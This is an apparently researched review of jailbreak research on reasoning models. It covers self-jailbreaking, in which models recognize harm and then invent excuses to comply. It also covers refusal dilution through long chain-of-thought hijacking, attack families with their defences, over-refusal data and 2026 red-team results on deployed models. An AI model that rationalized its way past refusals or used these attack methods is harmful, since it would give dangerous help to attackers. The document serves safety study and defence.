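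The models could also still recognize harm. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in their chain of thought, without being asked to. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, the models labeled 95–99% of them unsafe. This second result is weaker evidence, because every request in the set was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

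The pattern explains only some of the failures. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to look for the excuses, and it found at least one excuse in 20–60% of the failures, depending on the model. They checked GPT-5 against 250 chains of thought they had labelled by hand. About 94% of the chains it flagged contained an excuse, and it flagged 93% of the chains that contained one.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher share in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They attribute nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed to self-jailbreaking, and 93.7% of those from the full DeepSeek-R1. But they used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes prompts designed to trick models, and they defined self-jailbreaking more broadly, as any case in which a model recognizes the harm and then decides to answer anyway.

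In over 55% of these cases, the model decided that a warning or disclaimer would make the answer acceptable. R1 reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent in 40.9% of its self-jailbreaks, or about 38% of all its unsafe answers (0.409 × 0.937). The 38% figure is within Yong and Bach's range, so the two studies' findings differ less than their headline figures do.

### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

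Yong and Bach looked inside s1.1-7B to find out how it could recognize a request as harmful and still answer. They used two activation directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm, and obtained them as follows:

1. They gave the model's parent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 questions about safety, each under contrasting instructions. One instruction told it to help with everything and the other told it to refuse everything.
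2. From the responses that followed the instructions, they calculated the compliance direction as a difference between average activations.
3. They repeated the process with instructions to judge every request harmful or every request harmless. This gave the perceived-harm direction.
4. They then measured how far s1.1-7B's activations lay along each direction at the end of the prompt and after each sentence of its reasoning.

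The two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, so a model can become more compliant without perceiving less harm.

At the end of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning began, s1.1-7B's compliance score was strongly positive, while its parent model's was strongly negative. Training had therefore made the model inclined to comply before it wrote any excuse. This fits the Princeton finding that a model's decision is largely predictable from the first token.

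Self-jailbreaking sentences also shifted the scores during the reasoning, raising compliance by 3.1 and lowering perceived harm by 2.9 on average in 102 cases that Yong and Bach had labelled by hand. To test whether the sentences themselves were responsible, they went back to the point just before each one and had the model write a different sentence, repeating this until GPT-5 found no excuse in it. These replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. Everything earlier in the chain was the same, so this is good evidence that the excuse caused the shift.

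The comparison measured only the internal scores, so it is not evidence that the excuse changed the final answer. Yong and Bach came closer to showing this with a steering test, in which they added the perceived-harm direction to the model's activations immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, the model gave an accurate outline of how to carry out the request about 90% of the time. The stronger the steering, the more often it refused. Steering against the compliance direction also produced more refusals.

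The steering test shows that raising perceived harm can still stop the model from answering after it has made an excuse to do so. It doesn't show that the model originally answered because perceived harm fell, since a strong enough push towards refusal can make a model decline even harmless requests, as earlier work on refusal directions found. A more direct test would replace the excuse, let the model finish, and count how often the final answer changed.

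The changes in the perceived-harm scores are more trustworthy than the starting level, which depends on how the direction is calculated. One method suggested that s1.1-7B represented the requests as safe before it began reasoning, and another suggested that it represented them as very unsafe. In the one chain that Yong and Bach examined with both methods, perceived harm fell at the excuses each time.

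### Does switching off reasoning restore refusal?

If the excuses cause most of the harmful answers, a model should become much safer when it answers without reasoning. Yong and Bach cite work by Jiang and colleagues that found this, and argue that self-jailbreaking explains it.

Later results are less clear. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, which let Latif and colleagues compare the two using the same parameters:

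| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers without reasoning | Unsafe answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made every model somewhat less safe, although the difference was not statistically significant for the largest model. Most of the unsafe answers remained when the models did not reason.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that training a model on another model's reasoning generally weakened its safety, with and without a chain of thought. Like the Princeton study, it found differences between model families. Reasoning helped GPT-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air resist the stronger jailbreaks but made several Qwen3 models more vulnerable.

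These results suggest that reasoning training makes the model more likely to comply from the start and also gives it room to produce excuses. The first effect seems to matter more, at least in the Qwen3 models, but nobody has separated the two in the models that Yong and Bach tested.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The training method may also matter. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples word by word. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek used for R1, instead rewards correct final answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song et al., 2025) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without making a model less safe.

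Their argument treats a model as choosing among several ways of responding to a request. Training increases the probability of the ways that earn rewards. If s is how safe each way is and w is the weight that training gives it, then

|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E(w)

where Cov(s, w) is the covariance, which measures whether safer ways tend to get more or less weight, and E(w) is the average weight. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse a harmful request or comply with it. If training gives both options the same weight, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If compliance gets three times the weight, the chance of refusal falls from 50% to 25%.

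Rewards for correct mathematics should have little to do with whether a model refuses harmful requests, so on this account safety should hardly change. Cho and colleagues report that it held steady or improved on five sets of harmful requests. However, the theorem describes an ideal result for each prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to solve equations can also change how it responds to harmful requests.

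Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking after both kinds of training. Only one of their two examples of pure reinforcement learning, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, counts against Cho and colleagues, because the other, Nvidia's Nemotron, came from a model that had already learned by imitating R1.

Latif and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo 3 that was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics directly from the base model. It gave unsafe answers less often than the base model on one set of requests (35.1% against 39.0%) and more often on the other (39.2% against 35.4%). This is roughly what the theorem predicts, but the base model was not very safe, so it had less safety to lose.

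### Repairing a model with 50 examples

The loss of safety was easy to reverse, at least for plain requests. Yong and Bach used STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model recalls the relevant safety policy, explains how it applies and then responds. They added 50 of these to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained it from the original Qwen model. Its attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. The same method reduced a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

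The repaired Qwen model still produced excuses in about 37% of the chains of thought that ended in a safe answer. Its compliance score had fallen, however, and Yong and Bach conclude that this made it robust to its own excuses. This is another sign that the excuses alone do not determine the answer.

The repair was less effective against deliberate attacks. On WildJailbreak, the Qwen model still gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples would probably not have helped much, because doing so with the Llama model lowered its rate only from 24.6% to 21.4%. Yong and Bach suggest that the safety examples need to include adversarial prompts.

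*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that a small R1 model trained on STAR-1 refused every direct harmful request but gave unsafe answers 45% of the time when it had to infer the harmful aim.

Even fewer examples can restore refusal, but the model may also start refusing many harmless questions. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten STAR-1 examples, after which 98.1% of its answers to StrongREJECT were safe. Before this training, it answered all the harmless but suspicious-sounding questions in XSTest; afterward, it refused about 70% of them. When trained on all 1,000 examples, it refused about half. Yong and Bach did not measure over-refusal, so it isn't clear whether their repaired model learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or became more cautious in general.

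### The safety tax

Researchers call any reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

T = max(0, J₀ − J₁)

where J₀ and J₁ are the model's scores on reasoning tasks before and after safety training. If the score rises, the tax is zero.

Yong and Bach found no such loss in mathematics or science when they added safety examples to s1.1-7B's reasoning training. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on examples from the same STAR-1 set after it had learned to reason, and its average score on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. They also used 1,000 examples, compared with Yong and Bach's 50, so either the order of training or the amount of safety data could explain the difference.

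The number of examples matters for some kinds of training data. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on short, fixed refusals, its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600.

The tax also varies between models. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) and several of the other studies tested STAR-1 as a baseline for their own methods. The table gives average reasoning scores, which can be compared within a row but not between studies, because the benchmarks differ.

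| Study | Model | Before STAR-1 | After STAR-1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 81.3% | 79.6% | −1.7 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 85.8% | 77.0% | −8.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5% | 61.5% | −4.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.4% | 68.7% | −4.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill-8B | 67.7% | 64.5% | −3.2 |
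| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | 78.6% | +2.5 |

Most models scored lower, but the two results for Qwen3-8B go in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which tends to preserve existing abilities, and used partly different benchmarks. A difference of two or three points evidently depends on such choices. The loss of 17 points is much harder to dismiss, though it comes from a single model.

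#### What causes it

Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to training examples that are usually written by other models, which teach the trained model an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. To test this, they had s1.1-7B rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them. For the short refusals, this raised the reasoning score after training from 18.5% to 48.7%. For STAR-1, the score rose only from 40.7% to 44.1%, still far below the original 57.8%. Unfamiliar wording may account for much of the damage from the short refusals, but it explains little of the damage from STAR-1.

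Lee and colleagues had each model write its own safety training examples. They told the model that a request was harmful, recorded its reasoning towards a refusal, and discarded any response that a safety classifier rejected. After training on the remaining examples, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 9.1% of one set of requests, down from 35.1%, and its reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. R1-Distill-8B kept almost all of its reasoning ability, but STAR-1 made that model safer than this method did.

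Mao and colleagues kept the part of the reasoning in which the model recognizes the harm and rewrote only the part that argues it away. For Qwen3-32B, this cut the average attack success rate from 39.8% to 6.1%, and the reasoning score fell by less than one point.

#### Can developers avoid it?

Safety training by reinforcement learning may also avoid the loss in reasoning ability. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), training on STAR-1 lowered a model's score on a graduate-level science test from 49.2% to 47.5%, while the score after reinforcement learning was 49.7%.

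In November 2026, Sun and colleagues went further by building protection for reasoning into each training step. Their method calculates one update that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update. For example, if the reasoning update is (1, 0) and the safety update is (−1, 2), the safety update becomes (0, 2). This prevents the safety update from directly working against reasoning when steps are very small, but real training steps are larger and can still do some damage to reasoning.

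The 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose slightly, from 73.4% to 73.8%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The smaller model had a larger drop on a programming benchmark, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

Latif and colleagues, also in November 2026, trained VibeThinker-3B on only 30 prompts, half of them harmless. They made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy's answers, and moved the model towards the copies that scored better. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. They trained it only once, so another run might give different results.

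A large loss of reasoning ability therefore seems avoidable, but these averages don't measure over-refusal. Sun and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests across three tests, and 35.0% after STAR-1 training. With their own method, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data lowered that to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate.

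## Why very long reasoning can weaken refusal

Refusal can fail when a model's reasoning produces excuses for complying, as in self-jailbreaking, or when most of the reasoning is unrelated to the request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that commercial and open-weight reasoning models often complied with harmful requests after long stretches of unrelated, harmless reasoning. They warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publishing.

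One explanation, called refusal dilution, is that a long chain of thought weakens the internal signal that triggers refusal. Experiments support parts of this explanation well, but nobody has tested the whole of it, and some results suggest that length matters less than what the model is reasoning about.

### The pilot experiment

The researchers first gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, left it unchanged, or prompted the model to reason for longer than usual. The model complied with 27% of the requests with minimal reasoning, 51% with natural reasoning and 80% with extended reasoning.

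These gaps are too large to be chance, but they are weak evidence for dilution. The extra reasoning seems to have been about the harmful request, so there was little unrelated text to weaken refusal. s1-32B comes from the same project as s1.1-7B, the model in which Yong and Bach studied self-jailbreaking, so longer reasoning may have given it more room to generate justifications for complying. The prompt that asked for more reasoning could itself have made the model more compliant.

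### How dilution is supposed to work

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. A harmful request pushes the model's activations along the refusal direction. If it pushes them far enough, the model refuses.
2. To write each new token, the model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, and within each head the weights add up to 1.
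3. As harmless reasoning accumulates, the request becomes a smaller part of the text and receives less of the total weight.
4. Less information about the harm then reaches the point where the model starts its answer. The refusal signal falls, and eventually it is too weak to stop the model from complying.

Suppose that a request is 50 tokens long and that each of its tokens gets 20 times as much weight as a token of reasoning. After L tokens of reasoning, the request's share of the attention is

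(50 × 20) / (50 × 20 + L) = 1,000 / (1,000 + L)

If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 1,000-token request would get 50% of it after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 9% after 10,000 and 2% after 47,000. A real model can compensate by giving the request more weight as the text grows, which is how models find one relevant sentence in a long document. Dilution could therefore happen, but measurements are needed to tell whether it does.

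### Measurements on Qwen3-14B

Zhao and colleagues made most of their measurements on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers. They found its refusal direction in the usual way, then measured the strength of the signal as

R = h · v

where h is the list of activations at the last token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. R is therefore how far the activations lie along that direction.

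To study the effect of length, they kept the prompt the same and cut different amounts from the middle of a long stretch of harmless reasoning, leaving between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, R fell for harmful requests, especially in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. A smaller test on GPT-OSS-20B, with up to 8,000 tokens, showed the same trend less clearly.

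The main results support different parts of the explanation:

| Test | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusal direction during harmful requests | Attack success rate rose from 11% to 91% | Causal: the signal controls refusal |
| Add the direction during harmless requests | Compliance fell from 94% to 1% | Causal: the signal controls refusal |
| Lengthen the harmless reasoning | R fell | Causal for the signal, but not for the final answer |
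| Compare attention at 1,000 and 4,000 tokens | Attention to the request, relative to harmless parts of the prompt, fell from 0.190 to 0.158 | Correlation |
| Switch off six attention heads that attend less to the request as reasoning grows | R fell more than when they switched off six random heads | Causal: these heads support the signal |

The researchers did not test whether restoring attention to the request in a very long chain makes the model refuse again. Without that test, falling attention and the falling refusal signal may both be effects of something else.

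The attention ratio also measures something slightly different from dilution, because it compares two parts of the prompt. A growing chain of thought should take weight from both in proportion, which alone would leave the ratio unchanged. The ratio fell, so the model also shifted attention from the harmful part of the prompt to the harmless part. That shift could also weaken refusal, but the arithmetic above doesn't explain it. Zhao and colleagues also mapped attention in ten jailbroken examples and found most of it on the reasoning when the harmful answer began. This is closer to what they claim, but ten successful jailbreaks without matching refusals for comparison can't show what made them succeed.

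A weak signal partway through a chain may not mean that the model has stopped refusing, either. Ri and colleagues, who found that the outcome is usually predictable before the reasoning starts, also tracked how far apart refused and answered prompts were in the model's activations. The two groups were well separated at the first token and at the end of the chain, but much less so in the middle. Zhao and colleagues measured R at the end of the harmless reasoning, before the model turned to the request, so some of the lost signal might have come back by the time the model answered.

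The best independent support for dilution comes from safety classifiers, separate models that check text for harmful content. *LongGuard* (2026) measured attention in six of them and found that attention to a harmful passage fell as more harmless text surrounded it. When the test instead repeated the harmful passage, which removed the dilution, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. In these classifiers, attention fell because the harmful text made up a smaller share of the whole, not because the whole was longer.

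### Where the account runs into trouble

Zhao and colleagues tested whether GPT-5-mini becomes easier to attack at higher effort settings, as it should if longer reasoning were enough to break refusal. Out of 50 requests, the attack succeeded on 36 (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The 72% at minimal effort is hard to explain by long reasoning, because a model on that setting should have written very little hidden reasoning. Something about the prompt itself may explain much of the result, or the model may have written out its reasoning in the visible answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting and the length of the chain are related but not the same, and they don't report how long the chains were at each setting.

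Results from commercial models can also reflect safeguards outside the model. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), a different attack succeeded against GPT-5 14% of the time at minimal effort, 23% at low effort and never at medium effort. But at medium effort, most inputs produced an error message instead of an answer, and the researchers suspect a separate filter blocked them. A trend across effort settings may therefore be weak evidence of how reasoning affects refusal.

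Large amounts of unrelated text don't usually defeat refusal on their own. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 models on plainly worded harmful requests hidden in passages from books. With 64,000 tokens of context, the models avoided fully harmful answers 95% of the time on average, compared with 100% without the extra text. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, at 55%. The unrelated text in this test came from the user, and a model may treat its own reasoning differently. Still, the average drop was much smaller than simple dilution would predict.

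#### A sudden drop instead of a gradual one

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) propose a rival explanation in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They used a probe to score how likely a model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose early and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The models seemed to detect the harm throughout their reasoning but lose their tendency to refuse at the end.

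The researchers traced this drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. They also trained two small R1 models on 700 safety examples, chosen because the refusal score dropped most on them. On one benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the other. Training on all 40,000 available examples worked slightly better, so the training result doesn't confirm the theory, but switching off the heads is direct evidence that they affect refusal.

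Both explanations could be right, because Yin and colleagues studied ordinary reasoning about harmful requests, while Zhao and colleagues studied reasoning about something else. The models also differ. Zhao and colleagues made most of their measurements on the Qwen3 family, and Yin and colleagues found little or no sudden drop in that family's reasoning models. Both teams agree that reasoning plays a part. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

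### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

OpenAI found that longer reasoning made its models more robust when they had clear rules to apply. This is consistent with refusal dilution if what a model reasons about matters more than how long it reasons. In OpenAI's arithmetic tasks, working on the problem meant applying the rule about which text to ignore. Reasoning about an unrelated subject doesn't require the model to return to the rule or the request.

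*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* provides some evidence that more reasoning makes models safer when it is spent working on the request. In its main test, models had to piece together the harmful aim. With 64,000 tokens of context, GPT-OSS-120B avoided fully harmful answers 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort.

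The written reasoning can itself hold a refusal in place. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, gave a small R1 model 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. They then pushed its activations away from refusal under different conditions:

| Chain of thought | Activations pushed away from refusal? | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
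| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Newly written during the push | Yes | 94% |
| The newly written chain, reused | No | 48% |

The original chain of thought made the model harder to push into complying, and a chain written under pressure made it comply about half the time even after the pressure was removed. Refusal in this model therefore depended on both the text of its reasoning and a single activation direction. A chain about something else would presumably not support refusal in this way, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that, and they studied only one model.

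However, reasoning about the request doesn't always help. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* compared models with reasoning switched off and with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. The models refused nearly all undisguised harmful requests either way. For one type of disguised request, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 92.3% to 57.4% with reasoning, and GLM-4.6's fell from 95.2% to 70.6%. For an attack based on persuasion, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

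The paper attributes these falls in refusal to attention dilution. A simpler possible explanation is that a model has to decode some disguised requests before it can help with them, so without reasoning it may fail to understand them and look safer than it is. OpenAI saw something similar when its models reasoned too little to carry out an attacker's arithmetic.

Models can cope well with irrelevant material in other tasks. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) inserted errors, random characters and unrelated passages into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. The models still solved most mathematics, science and logic problems, often after expressing doubt and checking their work, although early disruptions did more damage. The insertions were short, so these results may not apply to thousands of tokens of unrelated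 reasoning. Refusal also differs from these tasks because a model has to return to the question to solve a problem, but it can complete a harmful answer without checking whether it should refuse.

It is a reasonable guess that the subject of a chain of reasoning affects refusal more than its length does, but no one has tested this directly. A direct test would compare how often the model refuses after chains of equal length, some about the request and some about an unrelated subject.

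### Types of attack and their defences

Refusal dilution is one of several weaknesses that attackers exploit in reasoning models. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers papers up to June 2025, before the work on dilution, and describes many attacks that fall into three broad families. They conclude that these attacks follow much the same logic as those on earlier chat models, though stronger reasoning allows more elaborate disguises.

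Disguised requests hide a harmful aim behind fiction, code or another form that the model can interpret but may not recognize as harmful. Defending against them requires judging what the model would be helping with. Developers can include disguised requests in safety training, and they can check the model's answer, since it usually has to be readable to be useful. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also recommends checking whether a model responds consistently to different versions of the same request.

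Other attacks supply or distort intermediate reasoning steps so that the model skips its own safety check. The model should treat reasoning that arrives in a user's message as untrusted, like instructions on a web page. Developers can also monitor the model's reasoning as it is written. *SFCoT* (2026) proposes a system that evaluates each step and corrects unsafe ones before the model continues, since filtering only the final answer would leave the reasoning unprotected.

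Gradual escalation spreads a harmful aim over several turns, each of which may look acceptable by itself. Catching it requires checks that run at every turn and consider the whole conversation. According to *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, a model can settle on an unsafe position early in a long dialogue and defend it from then on, while its refusal rate on the last turn looks the same as a robust model's.

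Dilution also targets the reasoning, but it draws the model's attention away from the request instead of corrupting the safety check. The obvious remedy is to bring that attention back before the model answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring the refusal signal during reasoning, or training models to keep attending to harmful text however long the reasoning gets. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* proposes feeding the original input back into the model's calculations as it reasons, which requires no retraining.

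Another option is to put a safety reminder inside the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues describe research in which such reminders worked better than reminders in the user's prompt, apparently because the model attended more to its own reasoning than to the prompt. But over-refusal rose in every model when Ri and colleagues tested such a reminder.

A separate classifier avoids that problem if it can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, but *LongGuard* suggests dilution may affect it too. It would probably work better if it read the request and the final answer without the thousands of tokens of reasoning between them.

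## Safety tests of deployed models in 2026

Research on self-jailbreaking and refusal dilution has relied mostly on small open-weight models. In 2026, several organizations tested much larger models already in public use. Two leading open-weight models refused almost every dangerous request when testers asked plainly, but complied almost every time testers used an effective attack. The best closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, were much harder to jailbreak. Part of that advantage comes from safeguards outside the model, which a developer can't impose on downloaded copies.

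### Two open-weight models under attack

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the non-profit FAR.AI report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three attacks that needed no expertise in machine learning, however, succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. Each took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare.

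Someone had already shared the quickest attack on social media for use against the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. Either DeepSeek had not tried to fix the weakness or its fix had failed.

V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks while jailbroken, whereas some attacks confuse a model so badly that its answers are of little use. *Security Stress Test* doesn't give the number of requests or explain how FAR.AI graded the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the difference between no successes and almost complete success is too large for grading errors to explain.

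In November, FAR.AI reported much the same pattern for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model answered 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but up to 99.4% under attack. The attack worked in every threat domain they tested and used the same short text each time, so an attacker would not have to adapt it to each question.

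### What a published refusal rate measures

A refusal rate is an average over whatever requests the tester chose. Suppose that a model answers a share d of direct harmful requests and a share j of those that use an attack. If a is the share of requests in the test that use the attack, the overall rate of harmful answers is

(1 − a)d + aj

Given Kimi's figures, a test in which one request in 100 used the attack would produce harmful answers 1.3% of the time, and the developer could truthfully publish a refusal rate of 98.7%. But the model would refuse almost nothing from someone who knows the attack and uses it every time.

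The direct rate still matters because many people who ask for something dangerous will not look for a jailbreak. It also shows that the model can recognize harmful requests, so FAR.AI's results suggest that the model learned to refuse but that its refusals are easy to override.

Adding a standard jailbreak test doesn't necessarily fix the problem. The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting attacks from a public benchmark, although FAR.AI's attacks on the model nearly always succeeded. Ubicloud also gave it only 84.4 for refusing harmful requests, compared with 100% in FAR.AI's test, so the two organizations evidently used requests of different difficulty. A good score against well-known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

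#### Agents and repeated attempts

A model's refusal rate in chat may not hold when it acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of 15 open-weight models by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena used 180,000 real conversations as the source for 735 requests that a model should refuse, which concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy. It ran each model on each request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models graded the results.

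On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Rates ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs, far more than the 0.3% of direct requests it answered in FAR.AI's tests. Arena's requests were generally less extreme than requests for weapons of mass destruction, which may explain much of the difference.

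Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when they began with a written response. Writing first may give a model a chance to refuse, but the difference could also arise because a model that is going to refuse has no need to call a tool. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking an action. A test that graded only the final message would miss those actions.

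Trying each request five times raised the average success rate from 15% to 28.8%, and the rate against MiniMax from 44.2% to 68.3%. If each attempt against MiniMax had independently had a 44.2% chance of success, about 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once (1 − 0.558⁵). The actual figure was lower because MiniMax tended to comply repeatedly with certain requests and reliably refused others.

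Arena has not yet published results for closed models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a separate comparison of AI agents.

### How closed models compare

Keeping a model's parameters private does not by itself make the model robust. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four closed models. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It split known jailbreaks into their basic components, wrote software to recombine them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts.

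| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so probably over $14,000 |

These figures assume a low-effort attacker who has FAR.AI's software. An expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI also held back some kinds of attack, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses this search could not reveal. Even so, a difference of more than a hundredfold under the same conditions is good evidence that some developers protect their models much better than others.

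More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The results for three closed models released in November 2026 were as follows:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting biological help from Astra after 24 attempts and from Neon after 11. Arena's results suggest that repeated attempts succeed less often than this calculation implies, although a skilled attacker learns from failures.

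In Gray Swan's public contest in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke at least one model. The success rate per attempt varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Their success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's much lower figures, because the tests differed.

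### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to discuss a whole subject, such as chemistry.

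The score is a weighted average in which refusals count for more than harmless answers. The choice of weight can change the ranking, as these invented models show:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score if refusals count for 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 70% | 84.0 | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| Permissive | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |

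The permissive model scores highest by a wide margin when the two rates are weighted equally, but at a 90% weight the cautious model scores highest and a useless model scores close to the permissive one. A user who cares about over-refusal therefore needs to see the two rates separately.

Four of the index's five evaluations are adapted from public tests. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. This makes the index more demanding than a set of direct requests, but it doesn't simulate a persistent attacker who develops new attacks for a particular model. The company plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

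The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out manipulation, where the right response is often a matter of judgement. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model would refuse, for instance, to promote a conspiracy theory.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters those services include, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. This fairly imitates what a motivated attacker could do with each type of model. However, the scores don't compare safety training alone, because a closed model can score well even if a filter blocks many of the requests.

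### Safeguards outside the model

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can add several layers of protection. One classifier can check the user's request and block it before the model answers. Another can check the answer and stop it if it becomes dangerous, which can work even if the request was well disguised. Some providers also monitor the model's reasoning.

Suppose an attack gets past the model's own refusals 10% of the time and past the classifiers 10% of the time. If the two failures are independent, it gets past both only 1% of the time. If the same disguises tend to work on both, the figure could be as high as 10%. Layers of defense therefore help most when they detect different signs of danger.

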